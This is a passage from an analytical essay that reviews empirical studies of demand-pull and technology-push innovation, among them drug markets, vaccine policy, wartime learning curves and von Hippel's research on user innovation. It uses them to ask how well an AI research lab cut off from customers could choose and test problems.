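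The design of the study made basic science look less important than it was. Comparing each weapon with its predecessor removed everything the two had in common, so Newton's laws got no credit. The teams looked only at work done after the Second World War, and they counted the transistor as one event like any other. The report warns that it did not examine the role of basic science, and adds that people who merely wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier would hardly have invented the transistor without knowing the physics of electrons in solids. Chidamber and Kon mention that supporters of demand-pull also cite the transistor as support for their view, because the telephone company AT&T wanted smaller and more efficient switches. Both accounts can be true, since AT&T's researchers used physics to solve a problem the company needed solved.

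The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, responded with a study called TRACES. It followed five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, through research going back as far as the 1850s. About 70 percent of the events it found were research with no practical mission, and this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. One of the five was magnetic ferrites, ceramic materials used in early computer memories. Their history began with work on crystal chemistry in 1895, more than half a century before there was any demand from computer makers.

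Each agency's study favoured the kind of research that the agency funded, but the findings are compatible because Hindsight looked at improvements to existing weapons and TRACES at largely new kinds of product. Hindsight found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Because Hindsight covered research only from 1945, it would have missed much of this slower research. Looking further back might still have added little for the weapons it studied, because the events it counted became rarer towards the start of its period.

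TRACES is good evidence that research can be useful without a customer choosing the problem. But the study began with five successes and traced their origins, so it cannot show how much undirected research produced nothing useful. For decades, nobody could have known that the work on crystals would matter to computing. An automated lab might produce such work much faster and still have to wait for somebody to find a use for it.

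### Following industries over time

Hötte's study of American manufacturing found no support for demand-pull, the idea that demand drives invention. The study followed the same industries in five-year steps, along with the trade and patent citations that connected them. If demand-pull were right, an industry should patent more after its own sales grow or its customers grow.

Neither kind of growth was followed by a clear increase in patents. An industry's past patents were a much better predictor. A 1 percent increase in them was associated with about 1.05 percent more patents five years later. Industries also patented more after patents rose in the fields whose work they cited. These technology-push effects were strongest after 2000, when electronics and computing were growing quickly.

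This contradicts Schmookler less than it seems to. He compared industries with one another, so he would have counted an industry that was always large and patented heavily as evidence for demand-pull. Hötte mostly compared each industry with its own past, so an industry like that would barely affect the result. The five-year steps could also hide a fast response. Schmookler found the best fit with a two-year lag and Scherer with no lag, so the extra patents could fall in the same five-year period as the extra demand.

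Matching patents to industries is another source of error. Fastener, button and pin manufacturing ranks among the top patenting industries in Hötte's data, probably only because so many patent categories map to it. Hötte also found weak signs of demand-pull in the industries that patent most relative to their sales. Earlier research had not settled whether demand drives innovation. Hötte cites a 1995 study by Paul Geroski and Chris Walters, who found that output drove innovation and not the reverse, and a 1988 study by Adam Jaffe, who could not separate technology-push from demand-pull.

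### What the correlations say about a researcher without customers

Schmookler's and Scherer's figures mainly show how inventors divide their efforts between customers. If sugar refiners stopped buying machinery, some of the engineers who design it would stop, but they could design something else. Scherer's straight-line estimate implies roughly zero equipment patents for an industry that invests nothing. This is not evidence that inventors would stop inventing if every industry stopped investing, because the data include no such case.

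The figures also do not show which kind of help from demand leads to more patents. An industry that invests heavily can pay inventors, show them its problems and report what goes wrong, and its patent count could rise for any of these reasons. If money matters most, isolation would do little harm to a lab with rich investors, but money will not be enough if the problems and fault reports matter more.

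Patents are also a poor way to detect a stall in which results keep coming but become useless. An examiner checks that an invention is new but does not wait to see whether anyone uses it. Mowery and Rosenberg pointed out that most patents never reach commercial use, and that firms never patent many of the innovations they sell. A lab that no longer knew what people wanted could keep filing patents at the same rate or faster.

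None of these comparisons establishes cause and effect. A new scientific discovery can make an industry grow and produce more patents at the same time, which would look like demand-pull even if demand had no effect. A better test requires a change in demand unrelated to the state of the technology, such as one caused by a war.

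## What happened when demand shifted for new drugs and wartime goods

Effective drugs increase sales, so a correlation between sales and new drugs would be as ambiguous as Schmookler's correlation between investment and patents. A change in demand that science did not cause is easier to interpret. If a market grows only because more people reach the age at which they need a drug, and more new drugs follow, the growth in demand probably caused them.

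Researchers have found such changes in the ageing of the American population, in government vaccine policy and in the Second World War.

### The baby boom and new drugs

The baby boomers, the large generation born in the United States after World War II, were mostly under 30 in the 1970s and mostly between 30 and 60 by the 1990s. As they aged, the market for young people's drugs shrank relative to the market for middle-aged people's. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn tested whether drug companies shifted their drug development to match.

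They began with a model of how many new drugs companies would develop for a disease:

n = max(δ(λ − 1)γY − r, 0)

- n is the number of new drugs per year.
- δ is research productivity, the average number of new drugs that each dollar of research yields.
- λ is how many times better each new drug is than the one it replaces.
- γ is the share of their income that patients spend on the drug.
- Y is the total income of the people who need it.
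- r is the interest rate.

The company with the best drug can charge up to λ times what it costs to make, because above that price patients would do better with the older drug sold at cost. This gives it a yearly profit of (λ − 1)γY. (By the model's own demand equation, the profit should also be divided by λ, but this constant doesn't affect the argument.) The profit lasts until a rival invents something better, which happens at the rate n, so owning the best drug is worth (λ − 1)γY / (r + n). Companies add research until one more dollar of it brings in one dollar on average, which means that δ(λ − 1)γY / (r + n) = 1. Solving this for n gives the equation. The "max" is there because n can't be negative, and it sets n to zero when the market is too small to repay any research.

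Suppose that patients with a total income of $100 billion spend 2 percent of it on a drug, and that each new drug is 1.5 times as good as the last. The best drug then earns $1 billion a year. If $1 billion of research yields a quarter of a drug on average and the interest rate is 5 percent, n is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2, or one new drug every five years. Doubling either the patients' income or research productivity raises n to 0.45, because the equation multiplies the two. If either fell to a fifth of its original value, n would be zero.

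In this model, better research tools can make up for a smaller market. If AI made drug research five times as productive, a market one-fifth the size would still get as many new drugs. But no tool could make up for having no market, because a new drug would earn nothing however little it cost to invent. The model also assumes that every invention works, regulators approve it immediately, and companies already know what patients want, so demand affects how much research is funded and on what, but companies don't learn from customers how to correct their mistakes.

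To keep new drugs from influencing their measure of market size, Acemoglu and Linn held each age group's spending habits fixed, using surveys from the late 1990s. They then calculated how the market for each of 33 kinds of drug would have changed between 1970 and 2000 if only the size and income of each age group had changed. They compared this "potential market" with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, including 2,203 non-generic drugs (those that were not copies of existing drugs).

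A 1 percent larger potential market was associated with about 3.8 percent more non-generic drugs. For the 442 drugs whose active ingredient was new to the American market, the figure was about 3.5 percent. The margin of error is wide, and the 3.8 percent figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.1 percent.

The number of new drugs of a given kind rose by about 4 percent for every 1 percent rise in their potential market. In a survey of doctors between 1980 and 2000, actual use rose by about as much, perhaps partly because more and better drugs attracted more users. So 1 percent more actual use went with about 1 percent more new drugs, which is the proportional response the model predicts when the interest rate is low. The survey figure is also uncertain, so the true response could be well above or below proportional.

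Acemoglu and Linn tried to rule out the possibility that science happened to advance fastest where markets were growing. Their estimates barely changed when they accounted for government research funding, earlier trends in approvals and the rise of biotechnology. But when they let each of 16 broad classes of drug follow its own trend, or left out antibiotics, the margins of error became too wide to rule out no effect at all. They also found no clear link between the American market and drug patents, which they called a puzzle.

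The timing suggests that companies planned far ahead. Introductions of drugs with new ingredients responded most strongly to the size of the market five years later, and a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, so companies would have had to start work 10 to 20 years before the demand arrived. No customer could have asked for the drugs that early, but anyone could see from population figures that the boomers would age, and an AI lab with no customers could use the same figures.

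These results show how companies divided their research among diseases, not how much research they did in total. Acemoglu and Linn adjusted for anything that affected all drugs in the same five-year period. Without this adjustment, the response of non-generic drugs fell from 3.8 to 0.22. The lower figure doesn't isolate the effect of market size on total research, because regulation and much else also changed over those 30 years. But it fits the view that a growing market mainly draws research away from other diseases.

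### A weaker response to worldwide sales

In *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) estimated that 1 percent more expected revenue brings only about 0.23 percent more new drugs. They used sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007. To exclude sales created by the new drugs themselves, they used only the part of revenue they could predict from population, national income and deaths from each group of diseases.

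At this rate, it takes about $2.5 billion of extra revenue to bring in one more drug, equivalent to $203 million a year for 20 years. That is plausible given what drugs cost. Dubois and colleagues cite estimates that developing one costs $800 million to $1 billion, including failures. People in the industry told them that production, distribution and marketing take about half of revenue, so a drug has to earn $1.6 billion to $2 billion to break even.

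Drug development could respond less than proportionally to market size for several reasons. More companies in a market may duplicate one another's work, the easiest discoveries may run out, and a new drug may need larger trials to prove it is better than existing ones. Competition also lowers prices. In a simple model that Dubois and colleagues use, four times as many patients support only twice as many drugs, because rivals cut into one another's profits. But revenue already reflects lower prices, so they cannot explain a weak response to revenue. In the model, a weak response to revenue means that each additional drug costs more to develop than the last.

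The gap between 0.23 and Acemoglu and Linn's figure of about 4 is smaller than it looks. Dubois and colleagues treat the 4 as a response to revenue, but it is a response to the potential market, and the comparable figure is about 1. Acemoglu and Linn also found a response of 0.22 for drugs of all kinds over time, but this probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. Dubois and colleagues also adjusted for changes common to each period, so the similarity between 0.22 and 0.23 is probably a coincidence. Dubois and colleagues studied a later period, when easy discoveries may have been rarer, and included countries outside the United States, where profit margins may be lower. Each difference may account for part of the gap. The two studies also measured markets differently, and Dubois and colleagues say it is hard to know how much this matters.

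The studies roughly agree in dollar terms. Acemoglu and Linn calculated that one more non-generic drug required about $1.5 billion of extra sales over 15 years, assuming that sales grew at the same rate as the potential market. If sales grew four times as fast as the potential market, the figure would be about $6 billion. The $2.5 billion estimate from Dubois and colleagues lies between the two.

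The effect of losing part of a market depends heavily on which of the two elasticities applies. If a market halved, a proportional response would halve the number of new drugs, but an elasticity of 0.23 would reduce it by only about 15 percent. Neither study includes a market that disappeared.

### What governments got when they promised to buy vaccines

Counts of approved drugs do not show which stage of research responds to demand. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), Finkelstein was able to study several stages because American vaccine policy changed abruptly three times. In 1986 the government set up a fund that protected makers of some childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older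 people, began to cover flu vaccination in full.

All three policies were meant to get more people vaccinated with existing vaccines, but they also made new ones more profitable. Finkelstein compared the affected diseases with 26 others. The policies led to about 1.2 more clinical trials a year for each affected disease, up from an average of about half a trial a year. Companies spent about 6 cents more a year on research for every extra dollar of yearly revenue they expected.

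The extra trials began within about a year, too soon for companies to have invented much. Finkelstein found no clear increase in patents or animal tests, even after ten years. People in the industry told her that companies routinely shelve vaccines after animal tests if they don't expect them to sell, and the policies apparently made some of these worth moving into clinical trials. New approvals rose only after seven years or more. In this case demand did little to produce new ideas, but it led companies to find out which existing ones worked in people. This testing matters because regulators eventually approve only about 40 percent of the vaccines that enter clinical trials.

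The extra research was not always useful. The hepatitis B vaccine was already about 95 percent effective, and the new policy was enough to get it to nearly all infants. Finkelstein counts the further $20 million a year of research on hepatitis B as waste, because a new vaccine could only take sales from the old one. Flu vaccines had more room to improve. The best one was 58 percent effective in 1993, and in 2003 regulators approved a nasal spray that was 85 percent effective in healthy adults. Finkelstein credits the Medicare policy with this vaccine and values the improvement at $4.3 billion a year, assuming that regulators would soon allow older people to use it, which they had not yet done when she wrote.

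Companies had also overestimated the demand for flu vaccine. Flu vaccination among older people rose after 1993, but no faster than before. Companies may therefore have funded the most valuable vaccine in the study because their forecast was wrong. Their forecast for hepatitis B was accurate, but it led them to fund redundant work. Expected revenue got companies to do research in both cases, but it was a poor guide to whether the research was worth doing.

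### Diseases of people who cannot pay

In Acemoglu and Linn's equation, Y is the total income of the people who need a drug, so one million patients with incomes of $50,000 are worth as much to a drug company as 50 million patients with incomes of $1,000. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that companies may do little research on diseases that mainly affect the poor, as the economist Michael Kremer had argued about malaria.

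In Finkelstein's data, companies began an average of 3.25 trials a year in the United States for new hepatitis B vaccines from 1996 to 1999, although an excellent one already existed. They began one a year for malaria, which had no vaccine, and none for tuberculosis or cholera, whose vaccines dated from 1950 and 1914. These figures omit trials in other countries, and a malaria vaccine may be harder to make, which could explain some of the difference. But the pattern is what one would expect if companies chose projects by expected profit.

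Even within the United States, Acemoglu and Linn found that early deaths from a group of diseases made no significant difference to how many new drugs companies developed for it, once they had allowed for market size. They measured early deaths by the years of life Americans lost by dying before 65.

An automated lab cut off from demand would therefore not always choose worse problems. If it chose diseases by the number of deaths it could prevent, it would probably work more on malaria than the drug industry does. It would still need money for trials, and Kremer proposed that governments provide the incentive. Finkelstein cites his argument that a promise of future sales may work better than a research grant when the goal is a particular vaccine. Under such a promise, public officials choose the problem and pay for the solution, while companies decide how to develop it.

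### How wartime factories cut their costs

Drugs are hard to invent but fairly easy to copy, whereas military equipment in the Second World War required factories to learn how to build unfamiliar machines quickly and cheaply. In 1936 Theodore Wright had suggested that the cost of building an aeroplane falls steadily as a plant builds more of them. Economists have since found this pattern, called a learning curve, in many industries. Governments often cite it when they subsidise a new product in the hope that production will make it cheaper.

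But a lower price also attracts more buyers, so high output may be a result of falling costs instead of their cause. The effects of experience and time are also hard to separate. If a factory's output doubles every year, so does its cumulative output, the total it has ever made. If its costs fall by 20 percent a year, the figures would look the same whether the factory was learning from experience or benefiting over time from better materials and methods from elsewhere.

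In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used the war to get around both difficulties. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what the fighting required. An official review in 1943 concluded that "a war cannot be run like an industry". Orders also rose and fell abruptly, so cumulative output no longer grew in step with time. Ford, for example, was building 400 M-20 armoured cars a month by September 1943 and far fewer the following spring.

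The researchers assumed that the cost of a product follows the equation

c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

Here c is the cost of one unit, c₀ is a constant, Z is cumulative output and t is time in months. The number b measures how quickly costs fall with experience, and a measures how quickly they fall with time alone. The estimate of b comes from how much faster costs fall for products, and in months, with faster growth in cumulative output. The estimate of a comes from the decline that would remain if cumulative output did not grow.

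They estimated this for three sets of records: hours of labour for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles; unit costs of 523 products near the beginning and end of the war; and price indices for contracts with branches of the War Department.

| Records | Average fall per month | Share due to time | Share linked to cumulative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour | 6.6% | 33% | 67% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 60% | 40% |
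| Contract prices | 0.8% | 54% | 46% |

Overall, Lafond and colleagues attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience and time. Doubling cumulative output cut labour hours by about 14 percent but unit costs by only about 4 percent. One reason may be that the labour records come mostly from aircraft, which improved quickly. During the war, factories also bought a lot of machinery, which saves labour but costs money.

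The split is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers had to estimate how much experience factories had before the war, and the share due to time could reach about 70 percent under other reasonable assumptions. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappeared when they let each branch have its own time trend. Earlier studies of single products also disagree. One found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant stopped growing when production slowed, and another credited much of the improvement in building Liberty cargo ships to investment in equipment.

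Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly figures on research spending for each product, so some of the gains they link to cumulative output may have come from engineers who were working on the product at the same time. The gains that came with time might not have happened in an isolated factory, because every product in the data belonged to the same booming war economy and firms could have learned from one another.

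The military chose the products and the government paid for them. Factories could see from their own labour and cost records which methods worked better, without feedback from soldiers. An AI lab that trains one model after another could learn from repetition in a similar way, as long as someone paid for the computers. But a factory's repetition improves how it makes a particular product. Many wartime designs changed little once mass production began, so lower costs are evidence that factories made the same machines more efficiently, not that they invented better ones.

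### Money with and without customers

Two lines of research on drug companies suggest how a lab might choose different problems if its money came from investors instead of customers.

Medicare Part D, a subsidised drug programme for older and disabled Americans, increased demand for the drugs that older people use. In *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation* (2014), Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla found that companies responded mostly with biotechnology products for diseases that already had several treatments. They found no increase in products that regulators had singled out for faster review. In *Does consumer demand pull scientifically novel drug innovation?* (2022), Dranove and colleagues measured novelty by how often earlier drugs had used the same scientific approach, and found that the extra demand mainly increased research that followed familiar approaches.

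Companies seem to respond differently when their own wealth rises. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, compared the chemical structures of drug candidates and found that companies developed more novel drugs after their net worth rose. Novel candidates were less likely to win approval but were based on more valuable patents. Companies appear to avoid some of these riskier drugs until they have enough money to absorb a failure.

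A well-funded lab without customers might therefore choose more original problems than one that depended on sales. The comparison is imperfect, though, because wealth let the companies in both lines of research take bigger risks on the science, but they still expected to sell whatever they developed.

Some of the most profitable choices also came from surprises during testing. Viagra came out of research on high blood pressure and chest pain, partly because researchers noticed side effects in a clinical study. The company Ardea accidentally discovered that an AIDS drug it was developing might work against gout, according to a *New York Times* article cited by Dubois and colleagues. It switched to gout and hoped for $1 billion in yearly sales, although the whole market for gout medicines had been only $53.4 million the year before. Ardea could have learned from population figures that more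 people were getting gout, but not that its AIDS drug might help.

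## Users as inventors and as finders of faults

Ardea came across a new use for its own compound while testing it. In many other industries, a product's users notice what is wrong or missing before its maker does, and some build a solution themselves. In the 1970s, Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began measuring how often this happens.

### Scientists who built their own instruments

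In *The dominant role of users in the scientific instrument innovation process* (1976), von Hippel traced 111 innovations in four types of instrument. The gas chromatograph separates a mixture into its chemicals and measures each one. The nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer uses a powerful magnet to reveal the structure of molecules. The ultraviolet spectrophotometer measures how much light of each wavelength a sample absorbs. The transmission electron microscope forms an image by sending electrons through a very thin sample.

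He asked experts which improvements had significantly increased what users could do with each instrument, and kept only those that a manufacturer later sold. He used scientific papers and interviews to find out who had built the first working version of each improvement. He credited the innovation to users if a scientist had built a version and used it for research before any manufacturer sold one.

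The results also appear in von Hippel's book *The sources of innovation* (1988). Users had built the first instrument of all four types. They had also made 36 of the 44 major improvements, and 32 of the 46 minor ones whose origin he could establish. In total, users were responsible for 72 of these 94 innovations, or 77 percent. He could not establish who had made another 17 minor improvements.

The Stanford physicist Felix Bloch suggested one of the improvements. An NMR spectrometer needs a very even magnetic field, and Bloch proposed spinning the sample to average out the unevenness. Two of his students built a spinner and showed that it worked. Engineers from the instrument maker Varian examined it in Bloch's laboratory, and the company was selling a version by the end of 1954.

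In cases like this, scientists chose the problem because it was holding up their own research, and their employers or funders paid for the work. They could check their solution by seeing whether the instrument gave better measurements. Manufacturers usually came later, to make the device more reliable and easier to operate, and to sell it. So these inventors needed very little from the market, but they needed research of their own to use the instrument for. Automated researchers inside an AI lab would be in much the same position when building tools for AI research.

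### New functions and better versions

Riggs and von Hippel (1994), in *Incentives to Innovate and the Sources of Innovation*, examined 64 innovations in two other instruments, Auger and ESCA. Both identify the chemical elements at the surface of a solid by measuring electrons that the surface gives off. Who developed an innovation depended strongly on the kind of improvement it made.

| What the innovation improved | Developed by users | Developed by makers |
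|---|---|---|
| New functions | 14 | 3 |
| Sensitivity, resolution or accuracy | 11 | 12 |
| Convenience or reliability | 3 | 21 |

Users, for example, were the first to adapt the instruments to image tiny magnetic regions in a material, while makers were the first to have a computer handle the adjustments. Riggs and von Hippel also found that the scientifically important innovations tended to come from users and the commercially important ones from makers.

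Users developed only 44 percent of these 64 innovations, compared with 77 percent in the 1976 study. The two studies covered different instruments and also counted innovations differently. The 1976 study started from improvements in what users could do, so it probably left out many of the conveniences that makers are good at developing. The share of inventions that comes from users therefore depends a lot on what counts as an invention.

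These figures suggest that a maker cut off from its users would lose some kinds of innovation more than others. It would still know that customers want a faster or more accurate machine, but it might be slow to think of something new for the machine to do. AI benchmarks mostly measure abilities people have already thought of, so an isolated lab could keep raising its scores and still miss new uses. However, the makers in the study were selling to scientists throughout, and some of their ideas for making the machines more convenient may have started as customers' complaints.

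### Why users see the problem first

Lead users can help a company choose problems in two ways. They are ahead of the market, so their needs are a forecast of what other people will want. They also gain enough from a solution to spend their own time and money on it, which is evidence that the need matters. Such a need is much closer to demand, in Mowery and Rosenberg's sense, than a wish is, even if no company has sold a solution.

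*Democratizing innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) gives the example of antilock brakes, which engineers developed for aircraft before car makers adopted them. Aircraft got them first because pilots especially need to stop before the end of the runway. A car company looking for better brakes could have learned more from aviation than from a survey of ordinary drivers.

Other needs come up only because somebody is trying something unusual. Von Hippel describes a mountain biker who took his feet off the pedals during jumps. The pedals spun while he was in the air, so he had trouble finding them again before he landed. He put a foam ring around the axle of each pedal to stop it from spinning freely. A manufacturer could easily have made the ring, but would have had no reason to until riders began trying the trick.

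Sticky information helps explain why the manufacturer often doesn't hear about such problems. Von Hippel measures the stickiness of information by the cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. That cost may be high because the information is hard to put into words, there is a lot of it, or the recipient lacks the background to understand it. Local information isn't always sticky, since a telegram could have carried the knowledge of half-empty steamers in Hayek's example. Because sticky information is costly to move, people tend to work on problems for which they already have most of the information. This fits the division of labour that Riggs and von Hippel found, since users know their needs and surroundings and manufacturers know their technology.

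Some companies avoid transferring the information at all by letting customers do the design work. Makers of custom computer chips, for example, gave customers software for designing their own circuits, so customers no longer had to explain every requirement to the maker's engineers.

Because stickiness depends on the recipient, it could be lower for an AI system than for a human engineer. A model trained on a wide range of text needs less background explained to it and can read far more records. Neither advantage would help with knowledge that nobody has put into words or recorded.

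Von Hippel and von Krogh suggest that in everyday life people often discover a need and its solution together, without having looked for either. Someone sees a new object and realises it would be useful at home, though they had never thought of the problem it solves. If this is common, even a complete list of people's stated needs would leave out many good problems. An AI lab could show people its inventions and see what they did with them, but its research would then rely on feedback from the outside world.

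### The comparison at 3M

The American manufacturer 3M tried building projects around lead users. Its teams looked for people at the leading edge of a market, and for people in other fields who had a more extreme version of the same problem, and then developed product ideas with them. One team was working on surgical drapes, the sterile coverings that protect patients from infection during operations. It consulted vets, who have to keep wounds clean on hairy, uncooperative animals, and theatrical make-up artists, who know how to attach things to skin without irritating it.

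In *Performance Assessment of the Lead User Idea-Generation Process for New Product Development* (2002), Gary Lilien, von Hippel and three co-authors compared five ideas from lead-user projects at 3M with 42 ideas from ordinary projects in the same divisions. 3M had funded all of them. Forecast annual sales after five years averaged $146 million for the lead-user ideas and $18 million for the ordinary ones. The forecast market shares were 68 percent and 33 percent.

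3M's own staff made these forecasts, and actual sales were not yet known. The researchers reduced the sales figures to allow for the company's past forecasting errors, but this would not correct for extra optimism about the lead-user projects. Staff who had spent months on a new method had reason to expect a lot from it. Von Hippel had helped to develop the method, and his co-author Mary Sonnack worked at 3M.

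No one assigned projects to the two methods at random, either. The lead-user teams were looking for major new product lines, while most of the ordinary projects were improving existing ones, so this difference in ambition may explain some of the gap. There were also only five lead-user ideas, so one or two very hopeful forecasts could raise the average considerably. Yamashiro and Akimoto (2016), in *Reviewing the Usefulness of Lead User Method*, noted that many researchers had cited the study but none seemed to have examined it thoroughly.

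Even if the forecasts were accurate, the comparison would show only that the choice of users matters, not what happens to a company without users, because 3M's ordinary projects drew on customers too. That finding would be encouraging for a lab with few outside contacts, since a dozen well-chosen experts might help it more than many typical customers.

### Faults that appeared only in the factory

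Users also find faults that designers missed. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examines why designers missed them, using the case of two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories. Both helped to attach chips to circuit boards. The "profiler" used a laser to check that dots of solder paste were in the right places. The "component placer", a robot arm with a camera, set each chip down with its metal legs on the dots.

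By the time of the study, the two machines had been in use for 18 months and two years. Users had reported 27 problems that were serious enough to repair and that engineers had traced to a cause. Users or developers had known about 5 of these before the machines reached the factory, but nobody had expected the other 22.

One surprise came from the placer's camera, which had to pick out metal patterns against the surface of each board. It did this well in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory, and the engineers who came to investigate found that it could not cope with light yellow boards. The sample boards the factory had sent the developers all happened to be green. Factory staff knew the colour varied but not that it mattered, and the developers had not thought to ask.

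In another case, the developers already knew that the chips would sit on solder paste. They tested the machine with adhesive tape instead, because using solder in the laboratory would have meant following costly rules on hazardous materials. The real dots of paste were mound-shaped and fairly firm, so a chip slipped sideways when its legs came down on the side of a mound.

Von Hippel and Tyre asked of each surprise whether the information needed to prevent it had existed while the machine was being designed.

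| Where the information was | Profiler | Placer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the factory, but the designers did not know it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| In the design laboratory, but the designers did not use it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Nowhere yet: the machine's users created it later | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Nowhere yet: other engineers created it later | 1 | 1 | 2 |

So the designers could in principle have foreseen the fault in 15 of the 22 cases, but it would have been difficult. A circuit board has a weight, a stiffness, a chemical composition and many other properties, any of which might interfere with some part of a new machine. Which ones matter also depends on the machine's design. The boards' yellow colour, for example, caused a problem only because the engineers had chosen a camera and lighting that could not handle it. In the factory, the machine was exposed to all these properties at once, and the ones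 that mattered made it fail.

The other seven faults came from changes after the machines had arrived. Operators of the placer often had to adjust where it put the chips, and they found that the quickest way was an obscure menu command. They asked for an easier method, which nobody had expected them to need because both operators and designers had assumed they would type in new coordinates. In another case, engineers elsewhere in the factory made the plastic film on the boards slightly thinner, for reasons unrelated to the profiler. More of the profiler's laser light then passed through the film and bounced off metal underneath, which made its measurements unreliable.

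The study covered only two machines and left out faults that the developers had caught in the laboratory, so it cannot show what share of all faults can be found only in real use. It still casts some doubt on the idea that an AI lab can rely on being its own customer, because the computer manufacturer was its own customer and its developers did not know what colour its circuit boards were.

### Learning by using

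In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), the economist Nathan Rosenberg called what people find out about a product by operating it, often for years, "learning by using". He distinguished it from the learning that lowers a factory's costs as its cumulative output grows. His main example was aircraft. Maintenance costs for the JT3D, a jet engine used on the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8, rose during its first year because the engine ran too hot for its lubricants and parts wore out too quickly. After engineers dealt with this, costs fell sharply, typically to 30 percent of their initial level over a decade.

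This learning changed both how airlines maintained the engines and how the engines were designed. David Mowery (2015) explains in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975* that airlines at first maintained jets much as they had maintained piston engines, with frequent complete overhauls. Experience during the 1950s showed that jets needed these overhauls less often. Designers then began to build engines in modules that mechanics could service separately.

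Operating experience also helped manufacturers to modify the aircraft. Douglas eventually lengthened the DC-8, raising its capacity from 123 seats to 251, which also required stronger engines and a different wing. Together with earlier changes to the wings and engines, this made the aircraft far cheaper to run. Some of the saving came from better materials and fuels from other industries, but Mowery notes that manufacturers relied heavily on close monitoring of aircraft in service when they made such modifications.

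Early users often pay for this learning. Rosenberg quotes Karl Marx as saying that the first firms to build a business on a new invention generally go bankrupt, and that the money goes to those who later buy the machinery cheaply. Marx was exaggerating, but a buyer who pays full price for an engine and then discovers that it wears out has in effect paid for part of its development. A lab without buyers would have to pay for all its testing itself.

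Sales and learning can also reinforce each other. In *Rosenberg's "Learning by Using" and Technology Diffusion*, Mukoyama models a producer that learns from its users' experience. Better machines attract more users, who give the producer more to learn from. In the model, strong demand and better communication both make a new machine spread faster.

But having more users does not always uncover faults faster. In a 1971 discussion of ever larger electricity generators, William Hughes pointed out that some problems appear only after a generator has run for several years. Building more of the same kind would not reveal them sooner, so he thought an industry should usually build between two and six pioneering units and wait. An AI company can quickly find a fault that strikes once in every 10,000 hours by running a program on thousands of computers at once, but this method would not find faults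 that depend on age or on people gradually changing how they work.

### How common are inventive users?

Von Hippel's instrument study included only innovations that a manufacturer later sold, so it left out home-made devices that nobody copied and products that manufacturers developed but failed to sell. The 77 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often users succeed. Thousands of other scientists may have built devices that were of no use to anyone else.

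Scientists who use electron microscopes are unusually capable of improving them, and in some other industries users innovate much less. In his later studies, reported in *The sources of innovation*, von Hippel credits users with most innovations in the equipment for making semiconductors, but manufacturers with 94 percent of those in tractor shovels and about 90 percent of those in plastics additives. He explains the pattern mainly by who could expect to gain most from innovating, which varied between industries. On that view, users invent when they stand to benefit, not because they are naturally more inventive than makers. Some industries would therefore lose few inventions if users stopped inventing, though manufacturers might still need users' complaints.

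Later surveys avoided looking only at successes by asking users whether they had invented anything. BBVA OpenMind's *innovation by users* describes fields in which 10 to nearly 40 percent of users had developed or modified a product. These figures are high, but researchers chose many of the fields because they expected to find inventive users there, such as members of extreme sports clubs.

A more representative survey found fewer. In *Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* (2012), von Hippel, Jeroen de Jong and Stephen Flowers surveyed 1,173 adults in the United Kingdom. About 6 percent had created or modified a consumer product for their own use in the previous three years, equivalent to nearly 3 million people. Fewer than a fifth of the innovations had spread to anyone else. Inventive users are therefore common enough to be a large source of ideas, but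 a company has to seek out most of those ideas.

### What somebody could have told the designers

The 22 surprises in von Hippel and Tyre's study give a rough idea of which outside signals people could write down for an automated researcher. In ten cases, the designers had the information but did not see what it implied. An AI system might do better here because it could compare hundreds of a circuit board's properties with the design, which would have taken engineers in the 1990s far too long. But to predict that the chips would slip, it would have needed to know how firm the solder paste was, either from good measurements or from a test with real solder.

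In the five cases where only the factory had the information, a short conversation would have been enough to get it. The fact that some of the factory's boards are yellow, for example, is not sticky once somebody knows to ask. But a large archive of factory records might not have included it, because nobody had a reason to record the colour. An automated researcher would do better if it could ask the factory new questions each time the design changed. The answers would be easy to get, but the researcher would still depend on a signal from outside.

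The information behind the last seven faults did not exist until the machines were in use, so no archive could have contained it. These cases support Reed's claim that some knowledge is created only when people act. They give less support to his conclusion that AI has to learn through deployment across the whole economy, because the two machines were in only a few factories and most of the mismatches that existed from the start were found within a month of installation.

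People have also described many of their needs online, in complaints and accounts of home-made repairs. An AI system could search these for lead users much faster than a team at 3M could. But its information would go out of date as people took up new activities, and it would miss most of what people never post, which probably includes many of the innovations in the British survey.

In AI research, a lab's automated researchers could both design the tools and use them. They would notice when a tool slowed them down, and they wouldn't have to pass the complaint to another department, where details could get lost. But if the researchers were copies of one model, they might share the same blind spots, much as everyone in the design laboratory assumed that the boards were green. The factory exposed that assumption by putting a yellow board in front of the camera. A lab that generated all of its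 own test cases would have to think of such exceptions itself.

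## Programs that set their own problems

A lab cut off from the world would need programs that generate problems as well as solve them. Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, built an early one in the 1970s. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that explored elementary mathematics without being given a theorem to prove or a question to answer. ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded the work. Lenat chose the starting point, and the program mostly selected its own tasks from there.

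### How AM chose its tasks

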